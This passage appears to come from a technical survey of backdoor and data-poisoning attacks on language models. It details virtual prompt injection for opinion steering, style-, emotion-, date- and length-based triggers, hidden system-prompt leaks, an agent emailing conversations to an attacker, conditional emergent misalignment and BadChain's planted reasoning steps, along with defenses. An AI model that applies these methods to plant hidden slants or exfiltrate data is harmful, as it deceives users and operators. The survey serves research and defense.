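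Context distillation normally applies the prompt to every input, whereas virtual prompt injection applies it only within the trigger scenario. Yan and colleagues also used a different, stronger model as the teacher. They tested a benign version too, with a virtual prompt that told the model to think step by step when solving reasoning problems. This raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 5.5% to 15.5%.

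### The precursor: spinning

An attacker in 2021 couldn't easily have produced the slanted answers. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) wanted a model to write favorable summaries of any news article that mentioned a chosen name. Training it on examples would have required many such summaries, and they were still trying to build a program that could write them.

They changed the training process instead. While the summarizer trained, a fixed sentiment classifier scored its output, and training adjusted the summarizer to raise that score when the name was present. The core of the loss was

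α × (error in the summary, without the name) + (1 − α) × (failure to be positive, with the name)

where α balances the two aims. Two smaller terms kept triggered summaries accurate and discouraged positive spin when the name was absent. Because a classifier reads words and a summarizer in training produces only probabilities, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the classifier "pseudo-words", which are averages of word representations weighted by those probabilities.

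The experiments used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, and BBC news articles. The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% with the trigger and was 40.3% without it. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Some of the spin was clumsy. For example, a report of an escaped lion became one of a "badass lion".

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a meta-backdoor because the attacker targets a property of the output rather than a particular output. The attack requires a task with several acceptable answers. A summary can be favorable and still accurate, whereas a classifier that labels a bad review positive is wrong. Steered opinions are therefore difficult to test for, since a tester has no single correct answer to compare them with.

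The 2021 attack could also spread through training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used their altered model to write 79,960 slanted summaries and added them to a training set of 204,045. A new model trained on the mixture wrote positive summaries of 53.7% of triggered articles. Yan and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples, probably because instruction-following models had made good ones easy to produce.

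### Results on Alpaca

The victim model was Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model trained on 52,000 instructions with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of this data, or 520 examples, with poisoned examples whose answers also came from text-davinci-003. In the opinion tests, the virtual prompt was an instruction to use a subtly more negative tone toward Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion where appropriate. ChatGPT judged the tone of the model's answers to 200 new requests about each topic.

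Researchers often call this target sentiment steering. The slant is in the model's own text, whereas other attacks make a model mislabel someone else's review. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a collection of standard backdoor tests, treats the two as separate goals.

The code test used a different scenario, requests for Python programs. The virtual prompt was an instruction to insert one harmless line, and Yan and colleagues searched for that line in the model's solutions to 164 programming problems. The table shows how often each target behavior appeared.

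| Model | Negative on Joe Biden | Negative on OpenAI | Negative on abortion | Line inserted in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Clean Alpaca, prompt written in the input | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| Alpaca poisoned with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Alpaca with a virtual prompt | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% | 39.6% |
| Teacher, prompt written in the input | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% | 95.7% |

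Without the instruction in its prompt, the poisoned model followed it more often than clean Alpaca did with the instruction in its prompt. This happened because the poisoned model had learned from a teacher that followed instructions much better than Alpaca did. On all three topics, its share of negative answers was within five percentage points of the teacher's. Training on the same requests with ordinary answers had almost no effect, so the slant in the answers caused the change.

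Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest topic because the model's training data already contained so much debate about it, whereas OpenAI was a recent subject. A simpler explanation is that the poisoned examples on abortion probably contained less negativity to learn from, since the teacher gave negative answers on that topic only 34.0% of the time even with the instruction in its prompt. When the virtual prompt called for a positive tone, answers about abortion changed the most, from 35.5% to 73.0% positive. Positive answers about Biden and OpenAI rose to 93.0% and 97.0%, but clean Alpaca was already positive about them more than 80% of the time.

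After the attack, GPT-4's rating of the model's answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while its rating of answers to general requests stayed about the same, at 5.1 before and 5.0 after. The rating of the teacher's answers fell by a similar amount when the teacher followed the written prompt, so the drop seems to come from the bias and not from damage to the model. After reading samples, Yan and colleagues concluded that people would find the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

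### AutoPoison

AutoPoison, the comparison method in the table, also deletes the added instruction after generating the answers, but it has no trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer ordinary requests with an added instruction to mention McDonald's, then trained other models on the answers without that instruction. One model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies. In a second attack, the deleted instruction was to explain why the model couldn't answer, and the trained model declined to explain in detail how airplanes fly.

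AutoPoison is meant to affect answers in general, so it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense. For their comparison, Yan and colleagues attached the virtual prompt to randomly chosen requests, most of which had nothing to do with the target topic. An instruction to be negative about Joe Biden, for example, has little effect on the answer to a request for a recipe. AutoPoison still raised the share of negative answers on all three topics, but by much less than poisoned examples about the topic itself did.

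### Why opinions were easier to plant than code

The difference between opinions and code is clearest at low poisoning rates. With 26 poisoned examples (0.05% of the training set), the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 26%. With 52 examples it reached 40%, and beyond 520 it stopped rising. Some test requests, such as a question about which president Biden had served under, left little room for criticism. The inserted line of code began to appear only at about 260 examples and became more frequent up to 1,040.

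Yan and colleagues offer three reasons, all of them conjectures:

- The poisoned examples asked the model to write programs from a description, while the test gave it unfinished programs to complete.
- The line could go anywhere in the program, so the model had no fixed position to learn.
- The line had nothing to do with the request, so it may have acted as noise in training. A negative remark about Biden is at least an answer to a question about Biden.

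Another of their experiments supports a fourth reason, that clean examples compete with poisoned ones. Alpaca's original data contained 131 requests for Python code and only seven that mentioned Biden. With 260 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 17.1% of solutions when the clean Python requests stayed in the data and in 29.3% when they were removed. When clean Python examples made up 1% of the data, the rate fell to 1.2%. Adding the same share of clean examples about Biden reduced the rate of negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%.

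The scoring may also contribute, because an answer about Biden can count as negative in many ways, while the code test required one exact string.

### Neighboring topics and larger models

Yan and colleagues measured false activation by asking the poisoned models about nine related topics for each target. In the model trained against Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. The largest change was for DeepMind, from 6.2% to 11.5%, in the model trained against OpenAI. The model trained to alter Python code also inserted the line in 3.0% of its answers to Java questions.

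The effect of model size depended on the target. With full training, the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca was about as easy to turn negative as the smaller one, but it inserted the line of code less often. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring noise in the data. They used LoRA, which trains only a small update, to test still larger models:

| Parameters | Negative on Joe Biden | Negative on OpenAI | Negative on abortion |
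|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 39.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28.0% |

The largest model was the most affected on every topic. The 7-billion-parameter model was less affected with LoRA than under full training, especially on abortion, where the clean LoRA model already responded negatively 12.5% of the time. This agrees with the finding that small updates can weaken ProAttack, although other training settings also differed.

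Larger OPT models were likewise more susceptible to AutoPoison's brand insertion. But Llama-2-7B resisted it better than two older models of about the same size when at most 5% of the data was poisoned.

### BadSeek

Context distillation usually compares what two models write. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a blog post, describes a backdoor that compares what happens inside them. Its author made BadSeek from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, by changing only the first of the layers that process the text in turn. If f is the original first layer, s an ordinary system prompt and s′ the same prompt with the attacker's instruction added, training adjusts the new layer f′ so that

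f′(s) ≈ f(s′)

The later layers are unchanged, but they receive nearly the same numbers as they would if the instruction were present. The training therefore needs no examples of bad output, and fewer than 100 system prompts were reportedly enough.

In one demonstration, the hidden instruction was to include a link to an attacker's script in web pages. In another, an assistant that screened emails for fraud classified anything from the author's domain as safe. The instruction is active for every input but visibly affects only certain tasks, so the condition is part of the instruction itself. The author says one could also tie the instruction to a particular system prompt.

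When asked for its instructions, BadSeek revealed the hidden one. The author expects that an attacker could easily train this behavior out, but didn't demonstrate it. The post gives no success rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

### Later tests

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the opinion attack on Llama-2-7b-chat using Yan and colleagues' topics and test requests. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the data. GPT-5-nano scored each answer's negativity from 0 to 10, and Das and colleagues divided the scores by 10. The clean model averaged 0.13. These scores measure how negative the answers are, so they aren't comparable with Yan and colleagues' figures, which are the share of answers that are negative.

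The table compares virtual prompt injection with ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had written itself.

| Topic | Virtual prompt, 5% poisoned | Virtual prompt, 100% poisoned | Own answers, 5% poisoned | Own answers, 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Joe Biden | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

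Das and colleagues conjecture that virtual prompt injection did better overall because its examples came from a stronger teacher, GPT-4. The results in the table fit this explanation when 5% of the data was poisoned, but when all of it was poisoned, the model's own answers worked equally well or better. A strong teacher may therefore matter most to an attacker who can contribute only a little data.

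Das and colleagues also trained the model to give a normal answer first and add the slanted one after it. This raised the average negativity under virtual prompt injection from 0.37 to 0.48, mostly because the score on abortion roughly doubled. No attack made the model much more positive, since the clean model was already quite positive. The model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed at its original level under virtual prompt injection. But the study didn't measure related topics, so its results don't show whether the negativity spread beyond the target.

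*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports another failed replication, in which several models were trained to be negative about Joe Biden but none gave a negative answer. The attack's success evidently depends on the model and the training setup, and the high success rates on Alpaca are a poor guide to results on other models. When Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

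### Filtering the data and asking for fairness

Deleting the virtual prompt leaves a mismatch between request and answer, which a quality check may detect. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded those below a threshold. For negative steering on Biden, steering on OpenAI in either direction, and the inserted code, this filtering reduced the attack's effect to about what the prompt achieves on a clean model.

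The filter was less successful against positive steering on Biden and against steering on abortion in either direction, though it still weakened these attacks. It removed about 82% of the training set, so the poisoning rate fell only if it removed a larger share of the poisoned examples. For negative steering on Biden, the rate fell from 1% to 0.15%, which means about 14 of the 520 poisoned examples survived. For positive steering, about 106 survived and the rate rose to 1.14%, apparently because the rater scored praise for a politician no lower than other answers.

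Yan and colleagues also added to each request a sentence asking for an accurate and unbiased answer. This had almost no effect on the opinions in the poisoned Alpaca models' answers and reduced the code insertion only somewhat. It worked better on GPT-3.5, lowering the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

A tester who has only the finished model can look for subjects on which its answers change abruptly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov inserted 40 company names into test articles, one at a time, and measured how much each name changed the summaries. The test correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger, though "Facebook" also produced a large change. *Propaganda AI* (2025) describes an audit that flags a model if its stance is nearly the same on every paraphrase of a question but differs from that of other models. The audit doesn't require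 a known correct answer, but it could also flag a model whose unusual stance has an innocent cause.

Both tests depend on choosing the right subject, and an attacker can make the behavior harder to find by adding a condition about the user. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a model to slant its views only when a user asks about policy and mentions having a federal role. The model answers other users' policy questions normally, so an auditor who varies only the topic won't find the slant.

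## Topics, styles, dates and lengths as triggers

The subject of a request can trigger a backdoor, as in the opinion attacks of Yan and colleagues. So can the style of a message, its length, or when it is sent. Because these triggers don't depend on a fixed string, an attacker may not have to insert anything, and a filter for suspicious words won't detect them. However, the attacker has less control, because ordinary users also write angry or long messages.

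### Learning a condition from examples

Suppose a restaurant owner wants the review application to label angry reviews positive, and contributes angry reviews with that label to the training data. Nothing in the examples marks anger as the condition, so the model has to learn it from what the examples share. If all the angry reviews are in capital letters, capitals predict the labels as well as anger does. The backdoor may then fail to activate on an angry review in lower case and activate on a neutral one in capitals.

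If the trigger is an angry tone, the attacker can help the model learn it, rather than a simpler feature such as capital letters, by varying the poisoned examples so that some are in capitals and others are coldly polite. The attacker can also add contrasting examples with correct labels. A mildly critical review in capitals, labeled negative, teaches the model that capitals aren't enough, and a calm version of an angry complaint teaches it that complaining isn't enough. Huang and colleagues used such examples for two-part triggers, where an attacker can list every incomplete combination. An attacker can't list every near match for a style or length, and so has to choose contrasting examples that come close to the trigger without matching it.

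### Writing style

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* tests six styles in an attack called BadStyle. The attacker publishes a model that a company uses to answer support tickets, then sends the company a ticket containing a passage in the chosen style. The model answers the ticket but adds the attacker's link. A language model makes the poisoned examples by rewriting ordinary requests in that style without changing their meaning.

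Training on these examples alone often failed. With 20% of the data poisoned, LLaMA-3.1-8B added the link to only 11.0% of requests in Shakespearean style and 1.5% of those laid out step by step. The link is a small part of a long answer, so it has little influence on the training loss. BadStyle therefore adds two terms:

L = L_standard + λ₁ L_force + λ₂ L_suppress

L_force is high when the link is improbable after a triggered request, and L_suppress is high when the link is probable after an ordinary one. L_suppress makes every ordinary request a stronger contrasting example. With both terms, the two success rates rose to 94.0%. An attacker who only contributes data can't use this method, because it changes the training procedure.

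The researchers then tested the backdoored models on 200 customer-support tickets, a kind of text they had not used to train the backdoor. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the false activation rate.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 100%, 1.0% | 100%, 2.5% | 97.0%, 1.5% | 99.0%, 1.5% |
| Shakespearean style | 98.5%, 1.0% | 97.5%, 3.5% | 94.0%, 0.5% | 98.0%, 0.5% |
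| Poetic style | 100%, 3.0% | 100%, 5.5% | 99.0%, 17.0% | 93.5%, 9.5% |
| Informal style | 92.0%, 3.0% | 90.5%, 9.5% | 81.5%, 9.5% | 87.0%, 2.0% |
| Legal style | 88.0%, 11.0% | 90.0%, 73.5% | 97.5%, 13.0% | 94.5%, 16.5% |
| Step-by-step layout | 100%, 3.5% | 97.5%, 2.5% | 86.5%, 10.5% | 95.0%, 36.5% |
| A fixed sentence | 99.0%, 0% | 99.5%, 36.5% | 89.5%, 2.0% | 96.5%, 17.5% |

On LLaMA-3.1, the legal style raised the rate of adding the link by only 16.5 percentage points, since the model added it to most ordinary tickets anyway. The model's false activation rate on general requests was 13.0%. Support tickets are probably closer to legal prose than general requests are, while very few are written in biblical English. But a trigger's similarity to ordinary writing can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed sentence also had a false activation rate of 36.5% on LLaMA-3.1.

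The researchers also put the rule in a hidden system prompt. GPT-4 then never added the link to an ordinary ticket. Its success rates for the six styles ranged from 59.5% to 91.5%. GPT-3.5 added the link to 26.5% of ordinary tickets when the trigger was legal style.

A filter for out-of-place words flagged 78.5% to 83.0% of inputs with a nonsense-word trigger, but at most 11.0% of those with a style trigger and none of those in biblical style.

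### Emotional tone

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used emotion as the trigger. They sorted emotions into four groups, by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. For each poisoned example, a language model wrote eight emotional versions of a request, and the researchers kept the one closest in meaning to the original. They poisoned 364 examples, or 1% of the training data. Four models of about 7 billion parameters then gave the attacker's fixed reply to 99.3–99.8% of emotional requests.

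Further tests showed that the models were reacting mainly to tone. The success rate fell to 0% when a rewrite removed the emotion from the requests but kept their meaning. It still averaged 93.1% when the researchers kept the emotional wording and normalized only capitals, punctuation and emoji.

Surface features still had an effect. None of the models gave the attacker's reply to plain neutral requests, but adding features to those requests produced these average rates:

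| Added to neutral requests | Attacker's reply |
|---|---|
| Capital letters | 3.4% |
| Repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Emoji | 31.0% |
| All three | 45.3% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, all three together produced the reply 65.6% of the time. As Liu and colleagues emphasize, no single surface feature explains the backdoor. But the 0% false activation rate applies only to plainly written requests, and a user who likes emoji could easily set the backdoor off. Adding neutral requests with emoji as contrasting examples might have prevented this.

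After further training with four passes through clean data, the backdoor still worked 94.1% of the time on Llama 2 and 90.4% on Vicuna.

### Dates and later events

A model with a date as its trigger can pass every test before release and misbehave afterwards. *Sleeper Agents* put the year in the prompt, so a tester could change it. In 2024, Price and colleagues studied a trigger that is harder to reproduce, news of events after the model's training cutoff, because testers can't use real headlines that don't exist yet. However, the model has to distinguish events that happened after its training from older ones it never learned about, so obscure past events could activate the backdoor by mistake.

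Liu and colleagues report newer figures for a simpler date trigger, the fixed words "Current year: 2024" before each instruction. The trigger worked at least 98.6% of the time on all four models, but after further training on clean data it worked only 80.9% of the time on Llama 2 and 75.1% on Vicuna. Because the test measures the response to a fixed phrase, it doesn't show whether the models would treat a later year the same way.

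Models without a backdoor also react to dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) covers the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 and reports that changing the date in the prompt can shift a model's output. A tester who gets different answers on different dates therefore needs to run the same test on a clean model before suspecting a backdoor.

### How a model can react to length

Many open models use rotary position embeddings to encode the position of tokens. These make attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, depend on the distance between two tokens. Longer inputs contain larger distances, so the model receives information about length even though no word states it.

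In MetaBackdoor, Wen and colleagues train models to use this information as a trigger. If L(x) is the number of tokens in the input, the condition can take three forms:

L(x) ≥ τ (a threshold)

τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂ (a band)

L(x) = τ (an exact length)

The attacker contributes examples that already have the required length and changes their labels. If the attacker padded short texts with filler, the model could learn to recognize the filler instead of the length.

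On news classification, all three conditions worked more than 96% of the time on four open models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. A clean Gemma-3-4B already gave the target label 25% of the time, since there are only four topics. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.4%, and it approached 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. The backdoored Gemma's accuracy fell by less than one point on other inputs, but by about 5.6 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

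Training with LoRA weakens ProAttack, but Wen and colleagues' attack still worked every time at all three LoRA ranks tested. This is probably because they changed the labels, whereas ProAttack keeps them correct.

To check that the model was reacting to distance, the researchers used a backdoor with a threshold of 90 tokens and inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, and changed only the position numbers. When they added the same amount to every number, the model still gave the target label 24.2% of the time, its normal rate for those inputs. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding padding that the model's attention ignored had no effect.

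Because position information varies smoothly, the model doesn't learn a sharp boundary, and lengths just short of the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Adding more clean examples near the threshold reduced these early activations but also lowered the peak success rate. An exact length was the most fragile condition. When the training data included 100 correctly labeled examples that met the condition, the success rate fell to 78.1% for an exact length but only to 94.9% for a threshold.

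### Stealing prompts and activating over time

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough. Their poisoned examples paired ten common system prompts with long questions, and each answer repeated the system prompt. The model learned to copy whatever system prompt it was given, including prompts that were not in its training data and, somewhat less accurately, random strings of characters.

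The threshold was 64 tokens. The model revealed unseen prompts in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. An attacker with ordinary access to the application only has to ask a longer question to trigger the leak. Because 64 tokens is only a few sentences, other users of a real application would soon trigger it too, unless the attacker chose a rarer length or added a second condition.

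The researchers tested a trigger that paired a nonsense word with a minimum input length. When they trained the model on equal numbers of each kind of contrasting example, it relied too much on the word and began to misbehave on short inputs. Adding more clean examples just below the minimum length corrected this.

In another attack, a long enough conversation activates the backdoor without anyone having to trigger it deliberately. A chat application resends the earlier messages to the model at every turn, so the input grows until it crosses the length threshold. The model then adds a tool call that would email the conversation to the attacker.

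| Length of conversation | Trials | Tool call containing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75.0% |

A trial counted as a success if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the test didn't check whether the email contained the whole conversation. An application that asks the user to approve each email could also stop the attack. Wen and colleagues describe the attack as a proof of concept. Other attacks use the number of turns as the trigger, which differs from the number of tokens because two long messages can contain more tokens than ten short ones.

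Retraining removed only part of the backdoor. After further training on news classification, the model still revealed its system prompt about 40% of the time when the input was long enough. Its accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so an accuracy check would not have detected the backdoor.

The classification attack still succeeded at least 90.5% of the time after improbable words were filtered out, and the small reduction came from the filter shortening the inputs. Wen and colleagues suggest that defenders test more directly by writing requests with similar meanings at different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in the model's behavior.

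### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can learn a harmful conditional rule without an attacker. Training on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers can reduce this effect by adding harmless training data, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the model may still misbehave in contexts that resemble the bad data.

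They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe recipes without fish. This has the same structure as a poisoned dataset with contrasting examples, because only the presence of fish predicts the poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, which have nothing to do with recipes. When the researchers changed the questions to mention fishing or the sea, some answers were misaligned:

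| Question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |

These are three selected questions out of eight, so they don't give the average rate.

The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on mixtures of insecure code and benign conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

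Training on benign data afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 benign examples. The rate of misaligned answers under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt. This is only about ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), but the original model gave none.

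A third remedy, inoculation prompting, trains the model with a system prompt that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. The added prompt can become a trigger. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to identify as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. The inoculation prompt told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the trained models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler, even when the question asked for that format. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time, and some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

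This suggests that the models reacted more to resemblance to the training prompt than to its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal representation of them is closer to that of the inoculation context. Text similarity alone predicted the behavior's return less accurately.

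*ContextLift* (2026) reproduces the effect of mixing in harmless data. General safety examples lowered misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but one sentence that evoked the field of the bad training data raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Using the safety examples twice didn't help. Examples that never mention the field can't teach the model how to behave when a user does, which is also why an attacker needs contrasting examples near the boundary.

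### How often natural triggers activate by accident

A natural trigger can affect ordinary users in two ways. The model may misjudge an input that doesn't meet the condition, which is false activation, or an ordinary input may really meet it. If q is the share of ordinary inputs that meet the condition, s the attack success rate and f the false activation rate, then the share of ordinary inputs affected is

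q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose 2% of customers write angrily, the attack works on 99% of their messages, and the false activation rate is 1%. The model then misbehaves on about 3% of all messages, and two-thirds of these cases come from angry customers. An attacker who wants to harm ordinary users may welcome such frequent misbehavior, but each case also gives the operator a chance to notice the attack.

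Most studies measure only f, and their results depend heavily on the inputs used. The BadStyle tests used general requests and support tickets, and Liu and colleagues tested neutral requests with and without surface features. Wen and colleagues measured activation near the length threshold but did not estimate how many real conversations would cross it.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports a larger test, with 5,000 general requests and triggers made of ordinary words from the user's field. A single trigger word activated the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of these requests, depending on the model. Requiring two words lowered the rate to 0.2% to 0.3%, and the attack still worked more than 94% of the time. At a rate of 0.2%, a service that handles 100,000 requests a day would have 200 unplanned activations daily.

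*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) counts how often candidate trigger words occur in three collections of chat conversations. The researchers chose "dormant", which is rare in all three but can come up naturally in a conversation about volcanoes or bank accounts.

In speech models, the trigger can be a particular person's voice, which a correct transcript does not reveal. *You Are the Trigger* reports a 90.2% success rate on the transcription model Whisper-medium, with 1.7% false activation on other speakers. On Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, false activation was 3.8% on other speakers from the collection used in training, but it averaged 26.1% on a separate set of recordings and varied widely between training runs. An attacker who tested only on the first collection would badly underestimate how often the backdoor activates on the wrong person.

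## Corrupted reasoning steps planted through the prompt

Topic, tone and length are properties of the user's input, but a model that solves a problem in steps also reads its own earlier steps. An attacker can therefore also plant a false step that leads to a wrong answer, as in BadChain, or use something in the model's reasoning as the trigger, as in DarkMind. Both are prompt-side backdoors.

### Why changing only the answers fails

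Suppose a restaurant's purchasing assistant has worked examples in its prompt and answers questions such as "What do 6 crates of tomatoes at $14 and 3 sacks of rice at $20 cost?" An attacker wants it to multiply every total by 2.1 when a trigger phrase is present. The attacker could add the phrase to some example questions and multiply their final answers, as in the attack from *DecodingTrust*.

This works for labels, where the target is the same word every time, but in arithmetic the target number changes with each problem. The reasoning in an altered example still leads to the correct number, say 6, but the answer given is 12.6, and no step explains the change. The model would have to infer the factor itself and apply it despite a coherent chain of steps leading to a different answer.

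In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this answer-only attack on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer 4.8% of the time when the examples included reasoning and never when they didn't. Altering more of the examples didn't help.

### One extra step

BadChain also writes the missing step into the examples. If a demonstration consists of a question q, reasoning steps x₁ to xₘ and an answer a, the altered version is

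[q + t, x₁, …, xₘ, x*, a*]

where t is the trigger, x* the false step and a* the answer that follows from it. The attacker then adds t to the user's question as well. For the restaurant's order, the model writes:

1. Tomatoes: 6 × 14 = 84
2. Rice: 3 × 20 = 60
3. Total: 84 + 60 = 144
4. Extra step: 144 × 2.1 = 302.40

The first three steps are correct. In the altered examples, the extra step repeats the trigger phrase and then performs the multiplication, which gives the model both the condition and the action. For yes-or-no questions, the step gives the phrase as the reason for reversing the answer. The attack may work on a model as strong as GPT-4 because it resembles the written rules of Zhang and colleagues more than it resembles ICLAttack.

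When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, its answers usually connected the phrase with the multiplication. With the answer-only examples, its answers described the phrase as having no significant role. These explanations fit the success rates, though a model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached an answer.

### The trigger and the share of altered examples

The trigger was either a nonsense string that looks like a face or a phrase of two to five words. A spelling check may remove the string, so the researchers had a language model generate rare phrases that wouldn't change the answer to a question. ChatGPT produced "in arcane parlance". For one task, PaLM 2, a Google model, produced "in the year 2023", which an ordinary user could easily type. On that task, the phrase worked 66.7% of the time on PaLM 2, and the nonsense string worked 99.9% of the time.

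The attack requires many altered examples. For arithmetic, Xiang and colleagues altered four or five of the eight examples given to GPT-4, and all eight of those given to GPT-3.5 with the nonsense string. The attack generally succeeded more often on GPT-4 as the share of altered examples rose, but when the share was too high, GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to almost zero. GPT-4 seems to learn from the clean examples when not to apply the extra step. GPT-3.5 needed them less, since its accuracy on GSM8K was still 69.0% with all eight examples altered, compared with 72.2% before any were altered.

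An attacker can find a share that works well by testing on about twenty questions. The trigger's position also matters for arithmetic. Moving it from the end of the user's question to the beginning cut the attack's success rate on GSM8K from 97% to 10%, while the rate on commonsense questions stayed near 100%.

### Results by model and task

The six tasks were two sets of school word problems (GSM8K and ASDiv), competition algebra (MATH), multiple-choice and yes-or-no commonsense questions (CSQA and StrategyQA), and joining the last letters of several words. The attacker aimed to make the model multiply numerical answers by 2.1, choose the next option in multiple-choice lists, reverse yes-or-no answers, and reverse the order of the letters.

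The table shows results for the nonsense string. Each cell gives the share of triggered outputs with the extra step, followed by the share with exactly the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Llama 2 70B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.7%, 32.8% | 89.1%, 48.9% | 79.2%, 60.1% | 97.0%, 89.0% |
| ASDiv | 83.7%, 47.9% | 95.7%, 66.3% | 84.6%, 73.6% | 95.6%, 87.8% |
| MATH | 82.4%, 5.0% | 84.8%, 24.8% | 57.8%, 30.5% | 82.4%, 47.1% |
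| CSQA | 66.4%, 46.7% | 99.9%, 77.1% | 78.3%, 60.8% | 99.6%, 87.4% |
| StrategyQA | 92.6%, 66.8% | 100%, 73.4% | 94.3%, 61.7% | 99.1%, 80.4% |
| Last letters | 40.0%, 13.0% | 63.4%, 35.1% | 89.9%, 67.8% | 92.6%, 87.8% |

The two figures differ because the model normally has to solve the problem correctly for the extra step to produce the attacker's answer. Llama 2 added the step to the algebra problems as often as GPT-4 did, but without an attack it solved only a third of those problems, so it rarely reached the attacker's answer.

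Xiang and colleagues conclude that models that reason better are more susceptible to the attack. Averaged over all tasks, both kinds of trigger and two ways of prompting, the extra step appeared in 76.6% of triggered outputs from Llama 2, 85.1% from GPT-3.5, 87.1% from PaLM 2 and 97.0% from GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the most accurate model, but PaLM 2 added the step slightly more often than GPT-3.5 even though its average accuracy without an attack was about ten points lower.

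Taking a majority vote over ten answers, a common way to improve accuracy, did not protect against the attack. In 41 of 48 comparisons, the attack did at least as well with the vote as without it. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but this attack produces the same mistake in most of the ten answers.

On GPT-4, the altered examples lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2.3 points. The loss was sometimes much larger on weaker models. GPT-3.5's accuracy on algebra, for example, fell from 59.6% to 42.6% with the nonsense string.

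### Shuffling the reasoning

Xiang and colleagues tried two defenses that scramble the demonstrations. One shuffles the reasoning steps in each demonstration, so that the false step no longer leads into the answer. The other shuffles all the words in the steps. The table shows the share of GPT-4's triggered outputs that contain the extra step, followed by its accuracy with clean demonstrations.

| Task | No defense | Steps shuffled | Words shuffled |
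|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0%, 91.2% | 37.7%, 83.6% | 0.4%, 53.5% |
| ASDiv | 95.6%, 91.4% | 37.8%, 84.5% | 0.8%, 55.4% |
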